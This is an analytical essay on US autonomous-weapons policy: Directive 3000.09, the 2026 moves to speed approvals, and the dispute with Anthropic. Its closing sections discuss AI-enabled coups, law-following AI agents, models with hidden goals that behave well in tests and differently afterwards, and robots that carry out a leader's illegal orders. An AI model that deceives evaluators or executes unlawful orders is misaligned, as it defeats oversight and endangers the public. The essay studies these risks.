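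Human Rights Watch says that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross have endorsed these elements in whole or in part. Mary Wareham, the campaign's founding coordinator, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) objects to what the revision does for weapons developers but proposes no rule of his own.

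Under the directive, a sponsor could seek approval for a loitering munition that searches a square of farmland for people by submitting it with test results. The critics' second rule would prohibit that weapon regardless of its test results. If the munition searched only for armored vehicles, within a small area and for 40 minutes, whether it was allowed would depend on whether an officer's choice of area, time and target type counted as meaningful human control.

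Human Rights Watch points to one line in the 2023 glossary to show how the approaches differ. According to that line, minimizing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch responds that never engaging might be the right answer for weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people.

The first two rules do not name a technology, so better software would not obviously make them obsolete. But if a munition became much better than a tired soldier at telling fighters from civilians, a ban on targeting people would forbid the weapon that made fewer mistakes. Horowitz told Schneider that in such a case the ethical arguments against the weapon are "not that persuasive", provided a human remains responsible. The critics' objection to machines killing people is partly moral, and a lower error rate would not answer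 it.

### The objections and the replies to them

Critics object that the directive forbids no weapon. Horowitz agrees, and he treats the contrary belief as a myth. He replies that a weapon nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review. But that review screens out only what the law of war already prohibits, and the critics want a stricter standard.

Defenders of the directive have their weakest reply to the objection that officials can waive senior review. Scharre himself writes that the waiver "effectively acts as an escape clause from the approval process entirely." Horowitz doesn't mention it in his 2025 defense of the policy. A defender could answer that the testing rules still apply after a waiver, but the claimed advantage of senior review is that senior people check the tests. A waiver would be most tempting during a wartime shortage, which is also when a program office would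 be under the most pressure to accept thin test results.

*The directive leaves its key terms open.* Human Rights Watch and Klare object that neither version explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is. The US government has defended the vagueness as deliberate, arguing that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting.

The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that it doesn't cover police, border agencies or the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. No Pentagon directive could cover them, so the complaint is really about the lack of a national law, and on that point the two camps are closer than usual. Horowitz told NOTUS in June 2026 (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of humans in decisions to use force into law. Such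 a law would not have to forbid any weapon, so it would meet only part of what Human Rights Watch asks.

Another objection is that the directive does nothing about proliferation. It lets the department approve foreign sales under its existing procedures, and Human Rights Watch warns that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country. Horowitz responds that the United States can address proliferation through example and diplomacy. The directive's ideas went into a political declaration on responsible military AI that 51 countries, including the United States but not Russia or China, had endorsed by January 2024. The American example has since weakened. CIGI reports that the United States joined China, Russia and Israel in refusing to sign a joint declaration at a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain.

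*The 2023 wording is softer.* Human Rights Watch objects to several of the edits, some more serious than others. "Shall" became "will" throughout, which a Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide. The definition of an unintended engagement changed from force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out indirect harm, such as harm to civilians from damaged infrastructure. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The definition also includes excessive collateral damage, which addresses much of the concern.

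Another edit is more relevant to who may direct a weapon. The 2012 text required systems robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text omits those words from that clause. The official explained that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act. The current text still covers unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system", but interference is narrower than loss of control. Someone who takes over a working weapon and uses it as designed has control of it, but it is debatable whether they have interfered with its operation.

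The objection that the Pentagon won't keep to its own rules has grown since 2023. In February 2026 the department rejected the limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on military use of its models, including a bar on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That inference is somewhat hasty, because a department can refuse a supplier's conditions and still enforce its own. Horowitz doubts that the Pentagon was asking Anthropic for such a weapon. He finds it hard to imagine that one built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, would pass the department's review.

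Schneider challenged the assumption behind that answer by asking what the rules are worth if a defense secretary tells commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general is left to object. Horowitz replied that this would be a problem of the Pentagon obeying the law, and a reason not to do business with it at all, but not an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. The reply is logically sound, but it concedes a good deal, because an internal review offers little protection if the officials who run it don't want to apply it. The June 2026 memorandum leaves the matter to those officials. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators.

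### Whom does a costly review deter?

As evidence of the 2012 process's rigor, Allen said that no organization in the department "has even tried" to get through it. Before the revision, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that nobody had yet triggered the full review, but he still judged that the policy had succeeded in establishing a commitment to human judgment and responsible behavior.

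A review requirement can protect people even if no review takes place. If an engineer proposes a munition that can't distinguish a tank from a combine harvester, and his superiors drop it because they know three senior officials would ask about that flaw, the policy has worked without leaving a record. But the lack of applications could have other causes. Sponsors may have thought autonomous weapons were banned, kept an operator choosing the targets to avoid review, or had nothing ready to submit. Breaking Defense observed in 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous programs were still experiments, which the directive doesn't regulate.

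Allen's own commentary supports the first of these. Its leading example is Colonel Pelini's mistaken belief about counter-drone weapons. If that mistake discouraged a proposal, the proposal was probably useful and quite possibly needed no senior review.

The review's value as a safeguard depends largely on whether it deters offices through paperwork and delay or through its demand for test evidence. Imagine two Army offices that each want to field a small batch of loitering munitions. One has two years of trials against decoys and farm vehicles, while the other has only an impressive video. Both must prepare a request, brief the staffs of three senior officials and wait. If the paperwork and the wait make both give up, the review has stopped a good weapon along with a bad one. If the demand for test evidence is the deterrent, only the office with the video gives up. A fixed procedure is also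 a greater burden on a cheap munition than on a bomber program, regardless of which is more dangerous.

A less burdensome procedure could make senior review a better safeguard, as long as the evidence requirements stay high and officials are willing to refuse approval. Klare tends to treat easier approval as looser approval, and Allen tends to treat an unused process as a rigorous one, but neither conclusion follows.

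In January 2024, while in office, Horowitz called the approvals "a huge bureaucratic lift". In May 2025, after leaving, he called the reviews "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist" and denied that they were an undue burden. Both statements can be true if the questions are familiar and the work is in getting such senior people to answer them. But they support different defenses of the policy. The more the checklist repeats requirements every weapon must already meet, the less it can add as a safeguard, apart from the attention of the people signing it.

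He thinks proposals are lost because people are deterred by myths about the rules rather than by the rules themselves. The three myths he names are that the directive bans autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop, and that it restricts research and prototypes. He also thinks a completed review can speed adoption, because operators who hesitate to use an unfamiliar weapon may trust one that senior leaders have examined.

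Although Allen thought some of the directive's burdens were imagined, he saw a real one in the need to keep retraining recognition software as the battlefield changes. He warned in 2022 that requiring a new senior review for every update could turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. He suggested that officials approve the methods for producing training data and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would require another review. He compared this to the way regulators treat software updates in cars. The 2023 rule on modified weapons is less specific. Officials could still write an approval along the lines Allen suggested, but they are not required to.

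### What the flow chart made cheaper

Allen had asked for a public diagram showing which weapons need review, and the 2023 text included one. Klare and Scharre, who disagree about much else, both think the revision made the process easier to use. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the old directive a sponsor did not necessarily know whom to talk to or how to begin. Klare told the same outlet that the new text was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

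The revision's chart made it easier to find out what to do, but it removed no signatures or tests. Elsewhere, the revision requires more proof, with new conditions on non-targets, AI principles and rapid reprogramming. Klare grants that the requirements became stricter in some sense. But he goes too far when he reads the text as telling designers that they can "ensure their approval" by methodically checking off its requirements, because any one of the three officials can still refuse.

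The critics have a stronger case against the wider exemptions, which remove the senior review requirement for the weapons they cover. For some weapons, this change made approval easier than the chart did. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" is a very elastic word in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself without senior approval, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them. An operator would have to supervise it, and it could not target people.

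The chart did not dispel the confusion either. Horowitz conceded in 2025 that the update "did not fully address" the myths. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, people operating autonomous capabilities have "always been in the loop", a phrase the directive does not contain. If the department's representatives describe the policy this way, a cautious program manager may well keep avoiding a category of weapon that the rules allow.

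### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement would remain whatever the evidence showed, because Human Rights Watch would want to ban autonomous weapons that target people even if the weapons worked well. Most of the rest depends on facts that the department could largely supply.

One open question is what happened to the proposals that never reached the three officials. Allen's argument holds only if most were bad ideas that sponsors abandoned because they feared scrutiny. If most were sound ideas, abandoned because of paperwork or a misreading of the rules, the review looked strict but was failing as a filter. Another question is whether the officials ever refuse a weapon or send it back for changes when a sponsor does apply. If they approve every sponsor who completes the process, Klare's term "road map" would be a fair description of it.

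The two sides also differ over how often the department uses waivers and exemptions to avoid review. Rare waivers and narrowly read exemptions would support Horowitz's trust in the department, while frequent waivers or broadly read exemptions would support Human Rights Watch's distrust. They also disagree about whether a military's wish for reliable weapons protects civilians. Test and combat records could help answer that if they covered civilian vehicles, such as tractors, as carefully as tanks.

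## The case for fewer approvals and faster fielding

Defenders and critics of senior review disagree about whether it is strict enough, but the Trump administration objects more broadly that the Pentagon requires too many approvals, which leave troops waiting for equipment that already works. It wants the commander accountable for the result to decide sooner, with fewer offices able to delay the decision. It issued several orders to this effect in 2026. Most do not change senior review, but one requires the department to update Directive 3000.09.

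### Delay as a danger

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the case most bluntly in a memo on weapons that jam or shoot down drones. He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would no longer hold back protection against drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). He told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction".

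An official who approves weapons has more to fear from saying yes too early than from saying it too late, even when the delay kills more people. If he approves a gun that then hits a friendly helicopter, investigators will find his signature. If he spends four months on the paperwork for a gun that works, and a drone kills two soldiers in the third month, probably nobody will connect the deaths to him.

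The administration's AI policy reflects the same impatience. A January 2026 Pentagon memo, quoted by KJZZ, set the goal of becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". In NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

In *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that Russia is fielding fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and that the United States can't match this by deliberating. "Indefinite caution," they write, "is not a neutral posture." The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because they say earlier in the paper that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself, though Russia has come closest. They also see a moral reason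 to send machines where people now go. After an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people.

A shorter review can save more lives than a longer one, even if it is less likely to catch a fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drones kill two soldiers a month at a base and a new interceptor would save one of them. Three soldiers whom the interceptor would have saved then die during a three-month review. If the review has a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would otherwise bring down a transport plane and kill the 40 people aboard, it saves four lives on average, a net gain of one. A ten-day review leads to only a third of a death on average from the delay. Even if it were half as likely to catch the fault, it would save two lives on average, a net gain of about 1.7.

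If the weapon is instead a loitering munition for a war that hasn't started, nobody dies during the wait, and the longer review is the better choice. Bondar and Mande could reply that the war may start before the review ends, or that a military inexperienced with such weapons will lose more people once the war starts. Those are fair points, but they depend on forecasts, whereas the soldiers at the base are already under attack.

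The case for speed is strongest for defensive weapons at places that drones already threaten. The directive already exempts most of those weapons from senior review, so the delays in getting counter-drone weapons to the troops probably come from lower levels rather than from the three senior officials.

### What the counter-drone memo changes

Hegseth signed the memo on 28 September 2026, and most of it concerns those lower approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its rules ("UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft systems). An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the body that coordinates the department's defenses against drones. If an official hasn't responded within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office. When testing indicates low or manageable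 risk, officials are to give interim or time-limited approvals before the longer paperwork is finished.

Other rules limit duplicate work. If another service or agency has already cleared equipment, officials must use the existing documents to speed up their own decision. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The department is also to set up a single process for letting tested systems operate on its networks, intended to cut the wait to days or weeks.

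These rules seem sensible, since a second safety review of an identical jammer for an identical use would probably find very little. The rule on legal reviews is harder to judge. According to the department's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. That is probably enough time for a familiar jammer. But for an interceptor whose new software has to tell a drone from a light aircraft, the lawyers need test results, and a lot depends on who decides when they have enough information for the 10 days to begin. If the interceptor is exempt from senior review, the legal review is also one of the few remaining checks that its sponsor can't write for itself.

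The memo makes it harder to refuse than to approve. An official who refuses must explain the decision in writing and may hear from the Secretary's office, while the published accounts mention no similar record for approving too quickly. Hegseth presumably intended this, since officials had the opposite incentive before. Whether he has corrected that incentive or overcorrected it will depend on how often well-founded refusals stand after they are escalated.

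The announcement lists four barriers, and senior review isn't among them, but it also sets a broader requirement that every "approval barrier" have an owner, a timeline and a route for escalation. An interceptor that hunted drones with no operator supervising it would need senior review. A literal reading of the memo would require the interceptor's sponsor to alert the Secretary's office if the three officials had not acted within a month. The announcement adds that the memo doesn't change the rules on operational use of counter-drone weapons or authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

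On 5 November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the September text. It kept the instruction on the risk of inaction but removed the role the earlier text had given to a deputy general counsel for the new office that manages unmanned systems. Components are now to send completed legal reviews to the Office of the General Counsel through the task force's own legal advisor. The corrected copy also dropped a line under which the deputy would have helped to coordinate "a fielding review". Vincent asked the Pentagon what had prompted the change and got no immediate answer. The change looks administrative, although the deletion leaves some doubt about whether the fielding review itself was dropped or only the deputy's part in it.

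### A command for autonomous warfare

At the start of July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered by memo the creation of an office called the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Hegseth went further on 30 September and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to deal with an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technological change, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

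A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, they signed a memo on 30 November that sets the dates. They want to confer with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send the President a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027.

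Accounts differ on how much of this needs a new law. Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command requires statutory authorization. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the President may create one under section 161 of title 10 and then notify Congress within 60 days. The second account seems better supported because it cites the provision and a precedent, the re-establishment of Space Command in 2019. Hegseth also wants the command to buy equipment and manage its own budget much as a military service does, and both accounts agree that these powers may well need legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

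Those powers matter because the directive assigns different duties to the people who build weapons and the people who use them. A command that both bought autonomous weapons and used them in combat would have both sets of duties. The attraction is that it would know what its troops needed, but it would also judge whether its own urgent purchase was exempt and, later, whether its own units had exceeded the approval. The November memo's mission statement is mostly about building and sustaining unmanned forces, so the command may do little fighting itself.

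There could soon be many more weapons to review. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an earlier Pentagon effort to buy drones, began in late 2025 with $225 million, and according to CSIS its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. In guidance of 1 October, the Army ordered faster work on autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, among other things, for fielding by fiscal year 2028. Not all of these will choose their own targets, but those that do will need senior review unless they are defensive.

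A shortage of reviewers can slow approvals as much as extra steps can. The office that helps programs apply the department's guidelines on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to the Government Accountability Office report that KJZZ covered. The office doesn't conduct senior review, but officials on AI projects told the auditors that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help, and the department could provide that without removing any safeguards.

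### What the White House asked of the directive

NSPM-11 covers the directive's update in a single long clause. The clause sets the 90-day deadline and the annual review, along with the aim that the department be deliberate in adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI.

The deadline for the update passed on 3 September 2026, and the latest search of news coverage and the web, on 4 December, found no new version. The department may have finished a text without publishing it. In April the Joint Staff revised the military's targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the change became public only after Bloomberg obtained the document, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* recounts. A secret new directive would be more surprising, since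 the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public and the Secretary must tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days. For now, sponsors have to work with the 2023 text while knowing that a different one is on the way, and that uncertainty may slow a program down.

The general policy in NSPM-11 places competing demands on the update. It calls for adoption "without delay", but it also requires testing and says that AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Applied strictly to weapons, that definition could be tougher than the 2023 directive, which lets officials approve a munition that nobody can call back after launch. A looser reading would count reprogramming the next batch as corrective action. The memorandum doesn't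 specify which reading applies, so whoever drafts the update will have to choose.

The phrase about the chain of command is just as ambiguous. The memorandum defines that chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful purpose. A system might "respect" it if the system does what its operator orders and no supplier can interfere. Or the phrase could mean that the system must not act for anyone outside that succession, such as an officer who has the controls but not the authority. The first reading fits the rest of the memorandum better, because the memorandum repeatedly raises concerns about suppliers and never mentions an operator exceeding his orders, but the wording is broad enough for a drafter to adopt the second.

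The annual review adds less than it seems to, because the department's own rules already require the responsible office to check every directive each year. NSPM-11 adds a presidential order and a reason, the speed at which AI is changing. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, put that reason in practical terms, telling NOTUS that six months after a policy on this technology is made, innovation has left it out of date.

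Outside government, some welcomed the order. Rocco approved of updating the guidance on military AI in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a policy group's statement issued the same day. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. That is possible, but the clause does not require fewer approvals.

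### Two proposals to move the line

The update could change how many weapons need senior review by changing only the definition of an autonomous weapon, not the review itself. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary in Just Security, proposes a modest revision, and CSIS proposes a much larger one.

A Just Security commentary recommends that the department define how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. The definition determines whether some offensive weapons count as semi-autonomous and are therefore exempt from senior review. In the earlier example, a tank formation scatters before the drone swarm sent to attack it arrives. If the tanks stop being a target group once they scatter, drones that search for them individually are choosing their own targets, and a swarm designed to do that needs senior review. If the tanks still count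 as a group for, say, an hour within five kilometers of where scouts first saw them, the same swarm is exempt. The commentary doesn't propose a limit, but it notes that if the drones violated the laws of war during the search, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

The commentary also calls for categories that clearly include AI that plans and carries out steps in an attack, and it warns that companies will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A precise definition would at least let a program office check the companies' claims against the rule.

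Bondar and Mande start from the software that directs the weapons. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and coordinates them through a system called Delta, which merges sensor reports, keeps drones out of each other's way and helps to identify friend and foe. They expect such software eventually to find targets and assign weapons to them without an operator. They would therefore apply the term "autonomous" to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is the software that commands one.

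| Case | 2023 directive | Just Security's proposal | CSIS's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swarm hunts tanks from a formation that has scattered | Unclear | Depends on the limits the department sets for a target group | Still unclear, unless the department also defines the group |
| Software on a server assigns drones to targets and orders strikes with no operator | A sponsor could argue that the software isn't a weapon | Needs a clear category, but the commentary doesn't choose one | Software is an autonomous weapon, so it needs senior review unless exempt |
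| Software ranks targets and an officer picks one | Outside the directive, arguably | Needs a clear category | Probably no senior review, because a person still intervenes |

The CSIS proposal calls for the military to move faster, yet its definition would send a new class of software to three senior officials for review. Under the proposal, any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction" would also come within the directive's scope, which could include the target-ranking software and much else. Software changes constantly, and if each substantial update to a system like Delta needed a new senior review, the department would either fall behind or start classifying every update as minor.

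Bondar and Mande's idea would save work if officials approved the directing software once, along with limits on the areas, targets and munitions it could use. A new type of drone might then be able to join without a full review of its own. But the software's mistakes would affect every drone attached to it, so the first review would have to be very good. They ask for evaluation tools that trace how a system reached a decision, and for trials in exercises before the next war. The directive already permits such exercises without senior review.

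### May a supplier restrict military use?

The January 2026 strategy also called for an "any lawful use" term in the department's AI contracts, so that suppliers couldn't rule out lawful uses. The next month the department clashed with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over issues including the company's refusal to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. They disagreed about who sets the limits, but the company did work with the military. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran.

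The department argues that elected leaders and the commanders under them decide how to use lawful force, that a company has no place in that chain of command, and that troops can't depend on a tool if its maker may object in the middle of a war. However, a maker may know better than the buyer what its model can't do reliably, and businesses routinely decline to sell a product for a purpose they think it's unfit for.

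Some of the dispute comes from treating two kinds of restriction as one. A company that can switch off a system during a battle has power over the operation that no commander gave it, while a company that rules out a particular use before signing leaves the department free to buy elsewhere, as long as there is another supplier. The department does have alternatives. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

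NSPM-11 supports the department's position. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring read this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is slightly narrower because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct, but a supplier that insisted on its own terms of use would have reason to worry.

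An agency head may grant an exception to keep such a supplier, but the exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. The Deputy Secretary's waiver of senior review for an autonomous weapon has no time limit, and the directive requires no such report. The administration has, perhaps unintentionally, put tighter controls on keeping a disfavored software company than on fielding a weapon that senior officials haven't reviewed.

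If suppliers can't set limits, the only limits left are the law and the department's own policies. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" holds the department only to the law. Skipping a required senior review would breach the directive, but the directive isn't a statute, so the supplier of the weapon's software couldn't necessarily object that the use was unlawful. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was stricter than the directive, which doesn't prohibit them.

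### Friendly fire, lost bases and the answer from the Pentagon

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the planned update. His objections are mostly military. He argued that weaker reviews would risk attacks on American troops by their own weapons and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. After such an accident, a host government might close its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy who understood this could try to cause an accident by fooling a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong people.

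This is a serious answer to the claim that approvals lead to deaths, because it also judges reviews by whether they save lives. A review that finds a weapon is vulnerable to decoys protects the troops near the weapon, and it may also protect the runway they need. But Gallego didn't show that the update would weaken the reviews. Nobody outside the department had seen a draft, and he relied on the memorandum's language about barriers and its 90-day deadline.

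Gallego asked six questions, including how the update would prevent friendly fire and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* noted that the department had disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS he had heard nothing from Hegseth's office. He also raised a broader concern that taking people out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war.

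The Pentagon answered the press instead. The official who told NOTUS that operators had "always been in the loop" added that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Another official, responding to Bloomberg's report on the targeting doctrine, said in the statement NDTV carried that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, it describes current practice, which the directive would allow to change. The statements also don't address Gallego's main worry, because an operator who is in the loop can still attack his own side if he trusts a wrong label on his screen.

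In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that NSPM-11 had replaced a Biden-era memorandum whose framework prohibited some uses of AI, subjected others to extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC called the new memorandum's treatment of rights "lip service." The White House described the old memorandum as outdated and a burden on adoption. NSPM-11 orders a new policy on AI use in national security systems within 90 days, so EPIC was partly objecting to a gap that the administration had promised to fill. EPIC's concern is civil liberties, and it doesn't discuss autonomous weapons, but with the older framework gone, more depends on what the updated directive keeps.

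NSPM-11 is narrower on accountability than the officials' statements. It makes commanders and agency heads answerable "at every level of command" only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It has no equivalent sentence about a weapon that hits the wrong target. The department relies on the ordinary responsibility of commanders for that.

There is a good argument for relying on one person who knows he will answer for the result, because he may take more care. When a dozen offices have cleared a weapon, each can assume that another checked it properly, and a commander can point to all of their approvals. This problem is smaller for senior review than for the clearances in the counter-drone memo, since senior review ends with three named people at each stage.

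However, a commander can only take care over what he can check. He can judge whether a village is too close to the search area, but he can't test on the day whether the software mistakes a combine harvester for a tank. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. An officer who approves an attack based on such a label may be fully accountable for the attack even though he had no practical way of knowing the label was wrong. Punishing him afterwards doesn't correct the data or help the people in the building.

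Command responsibility also assumes that the order came from someone entitled to give it. NSPM-11 refers to an "unbroken chain of command" from the country's voters to its troops, but it doesn't require an AI system to check or even record whose order it is carrying out.

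## The case for weapons that check who authorized an order

Supporters of authorization checks want a weapon to act only on an order it can verify as authorized. They argue that a leader who wants to use force illegally needs pilots, gunners and drivers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If machines do those jobs and carry out any order they receive, he has fewer people to persuade.

### When soldiers refuse

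In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They sent tanks into Moscow and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was assigned to storm the building, refused. The assault never took place, and the coup soon collapsed.

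Refusing an order doesn't always stop others from carrying it out. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters on a verbal order. He went to prison for it, and his army entered the city under other officers and killed civilians. Refusal protects people when a leader depends on many subordinates and can't easily replace those who refuse.

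In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if autonomous weapons replaced soldiers and obeyed one leader, he could stage a coup without any human support. They mean AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, able to control robots that do everything a soldier does. But they don't think the whole army would have to be automated, because small forces have overthrown governments before. Sixty troops were enough in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers were enough in Ghana in 1981.

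Those two cases complicate the premise that force needs wide cooperation, because a plotter may need only a few people to act as long as no one else intervenes. Soldiers can therefore check a coup in two ways, by declining to join it or by acting to stop it. A weapon that stays idle without a valid order provides only the first check.

### The duty to disobey

Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, American service members have a legal duty to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors. Lawyers often call these orders "manifestly unlawful". Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a soldier who obeys one can't use the order as a defense if he knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

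The duty is deliberately narrow. Soldiers may usually presume that an order is lawful, and anyone who refuses a lawful one risks punishment. An order must also come from someone with the authority to give it, but nobody expects a gunner to investigate whether his captain had permission to fire near a border. The duty also does not guarantee that soldiers will refuse. At My Lai in 1968, some American soldiers refused to shoot Vietnamese villagers, but others killed several hundred of them.

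A machine that was only as good as the average frightened soldier would be a modest safeguard. The worry is that it would be worse, because nothing would deter it the way the threat of prison can deter soldiers and officials from carrying out a criminal order.

### Software that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build something like the soldier's duty into AI agents, which it defines as systems that do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert. An agent should serve the person instructing it, but only within the law. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principal whenever they expect to get away with it.

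The military example is set in 2032. A president who is losing an election has AI advisors that can send her orders directly to the forces, an arrangement meant for crises in which she can't reach the secretary of defense. She uses one of them to order a team of military hacking agents to kill her opponent. The agents take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order, because carrying it out would be murder under military law. The President might escape prosecution, on a contested reading of the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the order would be unlawful either way. If a President who gives such an order is hard to punish, preventing the killing depends more on whether the people or machines that receive the order refuse it.

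Agents would read the law as lawyers do, rather than rely on a translation of each law into code. They would look up changes and consult human lawyers in hard cases. In high-stakes settings such as government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes the same requirement for any agent that receives government power, with proof that covers cases in which someone instructs the agent to break the law.

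The proposal's proponents are unsure which laws an agent should have to follow, and they might let it take some legal risks. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such questions, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they agreed. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether developers can technically align an agent with the law. It is also difficult to prove before deployment that a system will follow the law if it can behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Forethought notes that researchers have already built models with hidden goals to demonstrate this problem.

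Law-following AI also fits some military systems much better than others. O'Keefe and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that work through computers and leave robotics aside, although they list operating military drones among the powers a government AI agent might have. Software that commands a drone swarm might be able to read a statute, but a loitering munition that compares radar signals with a library can't, and it would be absurd to build one that could.

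### Spreading control over the weapons

Forethought also wants military AI to follow the law and refuse orders to break it. Its report describes a crisis in which a head of state insists that new combat robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

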